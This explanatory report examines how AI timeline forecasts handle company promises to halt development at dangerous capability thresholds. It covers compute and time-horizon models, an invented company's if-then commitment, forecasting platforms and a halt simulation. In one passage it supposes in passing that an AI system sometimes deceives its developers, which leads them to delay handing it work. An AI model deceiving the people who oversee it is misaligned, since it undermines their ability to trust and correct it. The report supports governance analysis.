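# Including AI companies' conditional promises to halt in quantitative AI timeline forecasts

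## What do AI timeline models calculate, and what is a conditional safety commitment?

An AI timeline model is a quantitative model that forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, called a milestone. It gives either a single date or a probability for each date. One recurring milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

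A conditional commitment is a company's public promise to take a stated action if a stated condition comes true. This report is concerned with promises to stop some or all work on more capable AI if a model turns out to be dangerous before the company has safeguards ready. By 2024, three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published policies of this kind. If a company keeps such a promise, the milestone may arrive later, and that possibility is easy to leave out of a timeline model.

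### From computing power to a date

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called compute. Counting operations measures only part of the progress, because researchers also keep finding algorithms that get more ability out of each operation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains its new model with four times as many operations as last year's, and better algorithms make each operation worth three of the old ones, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

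A compute-based model needs estimates of how much effective compute the milestone requires and how fast the supply grows. Suppose the milestone requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, and the supply grows twelvefold a year. The supply is 144 times today's after two years and 1,728 times after three, so it passes 1,000 times after about two years and nine months.

The 1,000-fold requirement is the hardest part to estimate. Early forecasters based theirs on the human brain, according to the survey of methods in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and their dates ranged over decades. Fast growth reduces the effect of such errors on the date. At twelvefold growth a year, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only eleven months. If raw compute stopped growing and only the threefold annual gain from algorithms continued, the same error would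 shift the date by more than two years, and the milestone would be over six years away. The date therefore depends heavily on continued growth, which a halt would interrupt.

### From a trend to a date

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. The series that AI forecasters use most is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, produces the series and explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to work through tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to show how the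 chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. The horizon also does not apply to every two-hour office job, because METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work.

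If an AI has a one-hour horizon that doubles every six months, its horizon reaches 64 hours after six doublings (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64), or three years. The time to reach any other target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the present horizon.

Forecasters run the same sum on other series:

- **Revenue.** The AI Futures Project put the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. Reaching $100 trillion, roughly the scale of the whole world economy, takes a 5,000-fold rise, which at that rate means six years, or the end of 2031.
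- **Coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's median estimates: an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling every five months of the part above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, so the answer is May 2028.

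In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra extrapolated from a best measured horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median guess to 24 in case the trend had sped up. About five weeks later METR estimated roughly 12 hours for a newly released model, though with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. METR warns that its task suite gives unreliable figures above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that abilities important for AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

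Errors in the level of the series have a limited effect on forecasts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about five months.

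Errors in the shape of the trend are far worse. If each doubling in the one-hour example takes 10% less time than the one before, the AI reaches 64 hours in 28 months instead of 36. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so the horizon passes every length within five years. Some forecasters think the trend must eventually follow a curve like this, which they call superexponential, because an AI that beats people at tasks of all lengths has no finite horizon. But the data barely constrain how strongly the curve bends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this one parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2049.

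There is also some doubt about how much progress a doubling represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizon estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would equal about five doublings, which would delay the forecast date by 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so adding a fixed delay would not correct the date.

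In practice the two families of model overlap. The AI Futures Project uses the time-horizon trend, and now also uplift and revenue, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and then estimates when a company will have that much. This takes more work than extrapolating a trend over time, but it lets the forecaster change the assumed growth of compute and see how the date changes.

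### Exogenous and endogenous variables

Suppose someone driving home overnight wants to estimate when they will arrive. They look up the roadworks and allow twenty minutes for them. This delay is exogenous, meaning it is set from outside the model, because nothing about their driving affects the roadworks. But the longer they drive, the more tired they get and the more often they need to stop, so the number of rest stops has to be calculated within the model, which makes it endogenous.

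Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model with one of each. Training compute, C, is exogenous; for their forecast they fed in OpenAI's own spending projections. The algorithmic multiplier, A, is endogenous: it grows according to how much compute researchers spend on experiments, E, and to how hard new ideas have become to find. In symbols,

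dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ sets how much experiments help and β sets how fast ideas run short. The time horizon then depends only on effective compute, A × C. After a while A settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training keep a constant share of the budget, and if horizon has a power-law relation to effective compute (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic), the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halve one and the other halves.

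If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, an AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. These forecasts, by Whitfill and colleagues, assume that research is always limited by compute and never by labour, so AI systems can't speed up AI research without more chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, research labour also depends on AI progress. Better AI does more of the research, which raises effective compute, which improves the AI further. The proportional rule takes some months to hold after compute growth changes, so it suits a lasting slowdown better than a short stop.

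A forecaster can add a halt to a timeline model as a fixed input, such as six months without training, or have the model trigger the halt when a value it calculates reaches a threshold. A conditional commitment is closer to the second, because its condition is a level of AI ability, which the model calculates.

### The if-then form

The Carnegie Endowment's primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the general form of a conditional safety commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to implement them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* puts the halt first, and work stops until the safeguards exist. The two versions are nearly equivalent, but the primer's wording makes it clearer that a company that prepares early never has to stop.

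An invented company, Larkfield, worries that a model might be able to break into a power station's control system without human help, and it makes that ability its capability threshold. Nobody can test this on a real power station, so Larkfield builds twenty mock control networks and, as its evaluation, has its newest model try to break into them every three months. Larkfield chooses to act if the model breaks into five of the twenty. That result would not prove that the model could break into a real power station, but acting then leaves a margin. The safeguard Larkfield requires is storage so secure that a well-funded criminal gang could not steal the model. It promises that if a model reaches five break-ins before the storage is ready, it will stop training more capable models until the storage is ready.

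In March the model breaks into two networks. In June it breaks into six, which crosses the threshold, and the engineers say that the storage required as a safeguard will be ready in October. Larkfield therefore halts for four months. If the engineers had finished the storage in May, Larkfield would not have halted. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both when the model will cross the threshold and when the safeguard will be ready. If the model crosses the threshold first, the halt lasts until the safeguard is ready. Otherwise there is no halt.

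Which work the company halts also matters. If it only delays a release, customers get the model later, but its researchers can keep training the next one and may still reach the milestone on the original date.

Real thresholds are less clear-cut than Larkfield's. The Carnegie primer notes that a model can look weaker than it is when testers prompt it badly, and stronger than it is when it has memorised similar problems. Most practical tests are also easier than the feared task, so failure is reassuring, but a pass leaves it unclear whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in a review of more than two years under its own policy. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, and the slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The date on which the "if" comes true may therefore be as uncertain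 as the date of the milestone.

### Extrapolating through a threshold

Suppose that Larkfield's models follow the earlier trend, from one hour today to a milestone at 64 hours in three years, and that they reach the power-station threshold at 16 hours, after two years. Someone who extrapolates the trend without accounting for the halt will forecast three years. If Larkfield keeps its promise and the four-month halt stops all its progress, it reaches the milestone after three years and four months. If a rival two months behind doesn't halt, the rival reaches it first, after three years and two months. Larkfield might also accumulate chips and ideas during the halt and recover part of the delay afterwards.

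Extending the straight line therefore assumes either that no halt happens at 16 hours or that a halt would not change the date. Some forecasters state the assumption openly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This forecast is conditional, meaning that it holds only if its assumption is true. To make it unconditional, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long a delay it would cause, and neither estimate can come from a trend fitted to years without a halt.

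## How have forecasters treated deliberate halts so far?

Most AI forecasters have left deliberate halts out of their models, and few have said so. For years this hardly mattered. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report gave a median of 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's survey of methods, and a six-month halt during those thirty years would have been tiny compared with the forecast's uncertainty. By November 2026, some forecasters thought that AI would probably take over AI research within about a year, and six months is a large part of that time.

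### Models that slow down only when money does

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then worked out when a developer could afford that much. The date depends on the price of compute, the progress of algorithms and the largest sum anyone will spend on one training run. The model has no term for a company that can afford the run but decides against it. A user can imitate a halt by holding spending flat for a year, but the model then treats the halt like a shortage of money, and chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving.

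Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built his Full Takeoff Model on the same brain-based estimate and added the effect of AI on its own development. In his model, spending grows faster once AI has shown its economic value and investors notice. This resembles a conditional commitment in structure, since developers change their behaviour when AI reaches some level of ability, but here the change speeds up AI development. The model gave 2040 for human-level AI with Davidson's original settings, but with newer data on compute and algorithms the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

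GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. It also calculates investment internally by weighing the current cost of more AI spending against the later gain in output, so spending slows when the gain no longer justifies the cost. This calculation can't produce a case where a company halts a profitable project because an AI model has become dangerous.

Epoch AI has been more open about its conditions elsewhere. Its *direct approach interactive model* gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050, but the notes limit this result to current trends "if continued", and the developers warn readers not to take it for their all-things-considered view. *AI 2030*, also from Epoch, argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly continue to 2030. But a forecaster of halts needs to know more than whether growth is feasible,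 because a company may be able to buy and power the chips and still have promised not to use them.

METR's time-horizon extrapolation has no spending variable to adjust. It extends the past trend, so it reflects whatever developers did during the years of data. Companies tested models before releasing them in those years, and METR dates each model by its release, so the data already include some delay for caution. If testing always takes about three months, every point moves three months to the right and the slope stays the same. The fitted line therefore accounts for routine testing, but not for a long halt of the kind companies have promised, because the data contain no such halt.

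Survey respondents can take deliberate halts into account, but the wording of a question can leave it unclear whether they should. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median answer was 2047. The condition clearly excludes a world war, but it is unclear whether it excludes a safety halt. A respondent who thinks such a halt would be wise might not call it negative, and one who expects it to last three months might not call it major. The survey also told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption, which rules out slow uptake by customers but doesn't settle whether to count slow development.

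So the median combines answers from people who probably read the condition differently. Even if they had all read it the same way, the median couldn't show how they allowed for a halt of a few months, because it depends too much on the definition used. For the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the median was 2116, which is 69 years later.

### Scenarios with a slowdown in them

Scenarios can show a decision to slow down, which trend lines can't. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of AI progress with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They wrote one ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation.

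The story's two branches separate in the autumn of 2027, months after AI has fully automated coding, so both endings have the same date for the Automated Coder. The decision about whether to slow down affects what happens between that point and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues had 2027 as their most likely year, with medians somewhat later, but the two endings don't show how likely a slowdown is.

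The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) goes further and excludes likelihoods from its scope. It has five scenarios on three paths, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. The officials built them from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Under capability they ask whether compute, data or algorithms will constrain progress. None of the six covers whether developers will choose to stop, though global cooperation comes close. The slow path therefore can't stand in for a halt, which, unlike a slowdown caused by lack of data, would leave a stock of unused chips available when work resumed.

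The office chose to leave any policy intervention by the UK government out of its scenarios, because officials are supposed to use the scenarios to test policies. If the scenarios already included a British response, a department would be testing its policy in a world where that policy, or a rival to it, had already taken effect.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published Plan A, a scenario about a deliberate slowdown. In the scenario, the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips under joint inspection, raise a shared ceiling on capabilities step by step, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI is around the level of top human geniuses. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario is a wish list and "isn't another prediction". The group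 therefore kept its thinking about deliberate slowing and its forecast dates in separate documents, and a month later it had to explain how the two were related.

### The AI Futures Project's clarification

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear about whether its dates were when it expected milestones to actually be reached, or when they would be reached if nothing such as government intervention slowed the work. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns. In practice they "hadn't thought much about this", and some were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns.

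The group said its forecasts would from then on be conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible", and it edited the supplement to match. It considers such a forecast more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. It had also just changed its model so that users could simulate policies that cut the compute available for AI development. The group was therefore willing to model the effect of a slowdown, but it left the probability of one out of its headline dates.

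These are the medians for the Automated Coder around the time of the change, from Kokotajlo and colleagues for the first two columns and Lifland and colleagues for the third:

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
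| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The clarification makes the columns harder to compare because the group doesn't say which authors had allowed for slowdowns before. If Lifland had allowed for them in April and stopped in August, some of his move from mid 2030 to January 2030 would reflect the new definition rather than new evidence about AI. If he had never allowed for them, the whole move would be a change of mind.

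The August ranges also show how uncertain the forecasters remain even when they assume no halts. Lifland's range extends to 2070. He sets his dates later than the model's mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because data may run short. A four-month halt is trivial compared with that upper tail, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who believes the early end of the range.

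What counts as "technically feasible" is also unclear. Halstead thinks that AI's judgement and alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, might delay the Automated Coder even when it has enough narrow technical skill. A company can't hand its coding to a system it doesn't trust. He treats this as a limit on progress and thinks the trend may already reflect it. Suppose a company has a system that could do the work but keeps people in charge for another three months because the system sometimes deceives them. One forecaster could call that a technical delay and another a deliberate one, so they would give different dates even if they agreed on all the facts.

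In November the group forecast that what Lifland and colleagues call the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone that comes after the Automated Coder, would arrive in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. An AI that can replace every human researcher can also replace the programmers, so the August medians of 2029 and 2030 for the Automated Coder no longer hold.

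The group has not settled on one method for estimating the new date. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates from late 2027 to mid 2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated runs that match METR's recent estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. They also estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

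The November condition is looser than the August one because it rules out only a "substantial" deliberate slowdown. A two-week stop by one company would break August's "as fast as is technically feasible" but would hardly count as substantial, so OpenAI's pauses of 2026 probably did not break the November condition. A three-month halt at the leading company would be harder to classify. In the same post, the forecasters call it "incredibly urgent" to pause AI development or substantially slow its pace, so they are advocating an outcome that would break their own condition.

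### What forecasting platforms ask

Metaculus is a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events and the site later scores them. A question about the date of human-level AI resolves when such an AI appears, regardless of what delayed it. Forecasts of that date are therefore unconditional, and they include the possibility of halts, wars, recessions and new laws at whatever weight each user gave them. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a 50% chance of general AI by 2030, aggregated from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold. Nobody can tell from that figure how much its contributors allowed for halts.

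A few forecasting questions have been directly about halts. In September 2023, jleibowich and will_aldred asked on Metaculus whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any of its models before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities (*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, question 18736). Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the question resolved No for all three companies in January 2025.

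That is weaker evidence about promises than it looks, because the question resolves No both for a company that found no dangerous capabilities and for one that found them and carried on. The first company has broken no promise. To estimate how often companies halt as promised, a forecaster also needs to know how often they found dangerous capabilities, which can't be learned from a No.

The same page lists a related question on whether one of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. By late 2025 the forecast stood at 0.1%, the lowest probability that Metaculus accepts. Such a low forecast was sensible with only weeks left, but it has little bearing on later years. Another question asked whether the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on AI autonomy before 2027.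 Forecasters put that at 22%. Part of the gap comes from the different companies and deadlines, but forecasters evidently thought a new promise was more likely than a halt.

Both questions about halts closed before OpenAI's pauses of 2026. Anyone who writes a successor will need to word the cause of the halt carefully. If a company stops training because its containment failed, but no test has found a dangerous ability, a question that requires "safety reasons" resolves Yes, while the resolution of one that requires "dangerous capabilities" is open to dispute.

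Forecasters could also ask for the missing probability directly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) estimated how likely a rapid acceleration of progress would be given hypothetical test results, such as AI matching top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Conditional commitments have the same if-then form, so the same people could estimate how likely a company is to halt if a test result crosses its threshold.

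### Should a forecast assume that nobody slows down?

The AI Futures Project's preference for conditional forecasts is easy to defend when the argument is about technology. A week or two after the November update, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that evidence of faster AI research has no bearing on the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect a slow transition usually think that this step depends on data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Because the forecast set deliberate slowdowns aside, he could address this disagreement about how AI works directly. If the group had included a guess about politics, he would first have had to work out how much that guess affected the date.

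Conditional forecasts are also useful to the people who might do the slowing. For example, a minister might be considering a law to halt dangerous training runs. Forecasters expect the milestone in 2028 without the law, but they publish 2031 because they think she will probably pass it. If she reads 2031, decides there is no hurry and drops the law, a forecast that was reasonable when they made it becomes wrong because she believed it. She needed the 2028 date. The Government Office for Science kept British policy out of its scenarios for the same reason.

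Years of studying scaling trends give a forecaster no obvious advantage in predicting what a board of directors will do under pressure from investors. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post wanted a second group to publish matching updates on policy and governance. That division of labour makes sense, but it only works if the second group exists and somebody combines the results.

Most people who use forecasts can't influence a halt, though. A college deciding whether to open a three-year programming course wants to know what the job market will look like when its first students graduate. If AI takes over coding a year late because companies halted, the graduates get an extra year of work, just as they would if the delay were technical. A date that assumes full speed is too early for this purpose, and the college can't estimate by how much.

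Unconditional forecasts are also easier to score. In August Cotra reviewed ten predictions she had made for 2026 on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and didn't have to ask whether developers had gone as fast as they could. AI systems had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which satisfied one prediction, and nobody had reported an AI that could organise a wedding for 100 guests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

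These scores don't show why the forecasts were wrong. A superforecaster who predicted slower progress than occurred may have misjudged the technology, or may have judged it correctly but allowed for a slowdown that never came. The two mistakes call for opposite corrections the next time a halt looks likely. So an unconditional forecast's score is hard to learn from unless the forecaster also wrote down a probability for the slowdown.

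Conditional forecasts have a worse problem, because a halt can distort the scoring without anyone noticing. One of Kokotajlo's methods measures how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put the pace at about 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and by August the estimate was 75%. The scenario reaches full coding automation 21 months after its April 2025 start. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would take 28 months, putting full coding automation in the summer of 2027.

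Suppose, for illustration, that every developer had stopped completely for two of the first 16 months and worked at 75% pace for the other 14. They would have covered 10.5 months of the scenario in 16 months, a pace of about 66%. Someone who extrapolates that pace gets 32 months. The right answer is 30, the original 28 plus the two months lost. The extrapolation counts the halt twice, as lost time and as a sign that AI progress is slower than it is. To avoid this, forecasters have to record halts even when they assume there won't be any.

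Readers also tend to miss the condition. The November update states it in brackets in the body, but its title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Anyone who sees only the title gets an unconditional forecast that the forecasters didn't make.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, handles this a little better. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if "we do nothing to slow down" and still have nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He adds that companies or governments may limit the pace or pause development outright, which would lengthen the timelines. He doesn't say how likely this is or how much longer the timelines would become.

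The conditional date seems the better one to model, but publishing it alone is a mistake. The AI Futures Project is right that a forecast is hard to use if it mixes technology and politics without saying so. But readers who aren't given a probability of a slowdown will mostly behave as if it were zero. Even a rough 20%, with a range around it, would be more useful and would give critics something to correct.

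### Why subtracting one date from the other fails

If one forecast includes halts and another excludes them, the difference between the two looks like the slowdown that forecasters expect. It usually isn't.

Part of the problem is that forecasters publish medians, and the difference between two medians can misstate the expected delay. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the milestone will arrive in January 2029 if nobody halts, and sees a 40% chance of a halt that delays it by three years. The expected delay is 40% of 36 months, or a little over 14 months. But the unconditional median is still January 2029, because the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving then, so subtracting the no-halt median from it gives a slowdown of zero. If the chance of a halt is 60%, the unconditional median moves to January 2032 and subtraction gives 36 months, although the expected delay is under 22.

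Averages would fix that, but "assuming nobody halts" has two meanings. It can mean removing any halt from every possible future, or keeping only the futures in which nobody happens to halt. The two give different results because companies are more likely to halt when AI is advancing quickly.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. The milestone is two years away in the fast world and six in the slow one. Halts happen only in the fast world, where a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. They happen there half the time and add two years. The average wait is four years without halts and four and a half with them, so the true expected delay is six months.

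Excluding the futures with a halt removes half of the fast ones, so slow futures make up two thirds of the rest, and the average wait for the milestone is four years and eight months. The unconditional average is four and a half years, so the halts appear to bring the milestone forward by two months.

The AI Futures Project's phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" most naturally has the first meaning. A platform that cancels a conditional question if a halt occurs, and scores it only otherwise, produces forecasts with the second meaning. The two kinds of forecast measure different quantities, so they are not directly comparable.

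In practice the comparison is usually worse, because the two dates come from different people forecasting different milestones. If a Metaculus date for general AI is three years later than Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder, part of the gap comes from the distance between the milestones and part from disagreement about technology. The rest reflects every non-technical delay, including laws and wars, and company promises may account for very little of it. To isolate the effect of those promises, one forecaster has to simulate each future twice with the same technical assumptions and random draws, allowing companies to halt in only one of the two runs. The average difference between the paired dates is the effect of the promises.

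## How can a halt be made a variable in the model?

A forecaster can extend any timeline model that simulates progress week by week so that a company in it can halt, then run each future once with halts and once without. Most of the numbers can come from the example of Larkfield, the invented company that fears its models could break into power stations.

### The quantities

Let x be capability, measured in doublings of the time horizon from today, and let g be its growth rate, which for Larkfield is two doublings a year. Larkfield's capability threshold, K, is 16 hours, or four doublings, and its milestone, M, is 64 hours, or six doublings. Without a halt, Larkfield reaches the threshold in K/g = 2 years and the milestone in M/g = 3 years.

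K is uncertain because Larkfield's threshold is stated in break-ins, while the trend is measured in hours. The forecaster has to guess how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can break into five networks out of twenty. If that guess is off by one doubling, the crossing date moves by six months. The simulation should therefore draw K at random from a range, as it does with other uncertain inputs.

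Larkfield also won't notice right away when its models cross the threshold. It tests every three months, so on average the crossing happens a month and a half before the next test. If each test has a 30% chance of missing the ability, the misses add another 1.3 months on average. By the time Larkfield finds out, the horizon has grown from 16 hours to about 22. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the misses as independent, and a badly designed test may miss the same ability every quarter. False alarms can also lead a company to stop before its models are dangerous. Let D be the date of the first positive test, whether or not the test is right.

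If the safeguards aren't ready on that date, the company halts with compliance probability p. The halt's scope, s, is the share of development work it stops. If a company whose effective compute grows twelvefold a year stops enlarging its training runs but continues experiments, only the threefold growth from better algorithms remains. On a logarithmic scale, that is 44% of the normal pace, so s is 56%. The equations Whitfill and colleagues use suit this calculation because they treat training compute and experimental compute separately.

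Stricter halts can also let some AI progress continue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers making companies spend all their compute on serving customers, which would rule out frontier training. A company could still generate training data in advance, and its staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

The forecaster also needs a rule for resuming. The simplest is that the company carries on from where it stopped, at the old pace. One calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) holds compute constant during the pause, so a twelve-month pause delays everything afterwards by twelve months. But chip deliveries usually continue when training stops. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lets compute keep doubling every six months during a pause. With Gan's settings, a company that pauses for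 a year at the start of an 18-month stretch of development, then uses its usual share of the larger stock of chips, finishes only about five months late. The resuming rule can therefore matter as much as the length of the halt.

### States and a simulation loop

At any moment the company is in one of five states.

| State | Pace of capability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | g | A test falls due |
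| Under evaluation | g, unless the company stops work to test | Back to developing if the test is negative or the safeguards are ready; otherwise halted or promise revised |
| Halted | (1 − s) × g | Resumed when the safeguards are ready, or promise revised if the company gives up waiting |
| Resumed | g, or faster for a while | A test falls due for the next threshold |
| Promise revised | g | The company carries on, perhaps under a weaker promise |

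"Promise revised" covers both a company that openly rewrites its policy and one that quietly ignores it, because capability grows at the same pace either way. The simulation then runs as follows.

1. Draw a value for each uncertain technical quantity: the pace, the milestone, the threshold, the date on which the safeguards will be ready, and the error of each future test.
2. Move the clock forward by a week and raise capability by a week's growth at the pace for the current state.
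3. If a test is due, compare capability with the threshold and apply the error drawn for that test.
4. If the test is positive and the safeguards aren't ready, calculate p from the company's circumstances in that week, then draw whether it halts or revises its promise.
5. If the company has already halted, check the safeguards. If they are ready, it resumes. If not, draw whether it gives up waiting.
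6. If capability has reached M, record the date. Otherwise return to step 2.
7. Run the same future again with the draws from step 1 and with p fixed at zero. The difference between the two dates is the delay.
8. Repeat everything a few thousand times.

If the model includes rivals, each developer gets its own copy of steps 1 to 6, and the earliest date is the first arrival.

### A halt that lasts until the safeguards are ready

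A forecaster could pick the length of a halt directly, say six months. But the if-then form already implies a length. Let R be the date on which the safeguards are ready. A company that keeps its promise stops on date D and starts again on date R, so the length of the halt is

L = max(0, R − D).

If the safeguards come first, R − D is negative and L is zero, so Larkfield's promise could be sincere and still cause no delay.

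For a halt that stops all work, the rule also gives the date of the milestone. Assume for simplicity that Larkfield detects the crossing at once. It then works up to the threshold, waits if it has to, and covers the remaining distance, which puts the milestone at

max(K/g, R) + (M − K)/g.

With the storage ready after 28 months and 12 more needed for the last two doublings, this gives the same 40 months as before.

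Suppose AI improves faster than expected and each doubling takes four months. Without a halt, Larkfield would reach the milestone after 24 months, a year earlier than at the slower pace. But it crosses the threshold after 16 months, and the builders still need until month 28. The halt therefore lasts a year instead of four months, and Larkfield reaches the milestone after 36 months. The halt reduces the gap between the fast and slow cases from twelve months to four. When a halt is likely, the forecaster may learn more from estimating when the storage will be finished than from refining the trend in AI ability.

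Poor testing shortens the halt. If Larkfield takes 2.8 months to notice the crossing, as in the earlier example, it halts for only 1.2 months, because the builders have been working in the meantime. The milestone therefore comes earlier, and the company has had a dangerous model for almost three months without knowing it.

A forecaster who puts single best guesses for R and D into the rule will underestimate the delay. Suppose Larkfield plans to finish the storage four months before its models cross the threshold. The best guesses then give a halt of zero. But both dates are uncertain, and if the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, the storage is late in a quarter of the simulated futures. The halt averages 3.6 months in those futures and 0.9 months across all the simulated futures. Early finishes don't offset late ones because a halt can't be shorter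 than zero.

The definition of "ready" can matter more than any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* criticises a clause under which a company halts development until it has specified the safeguards for its most dangerous level of capability. The clause doesn't require evidence that those safeguards are sufficient. If Larkfield had promised only to specify its storage, R would be the date an engineer finished the specification, perhaps a year before the storage existed.

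### Three ways to trigger the halt

The simplest method is a switch. The forecaster picks a start date and length for the halt, then runs the model with and without it. *AI 2027* has something like this in its plot, but its numerical forecasts are in separate appendices, as the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) notes. The AI Futures Project has since added a switch to its model. With the switch on, limits begin when companies reach the Automated Coder. Companies must then spend 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capability. The forecasters assume that the safety research improves capability as much as another 5% of compute would.

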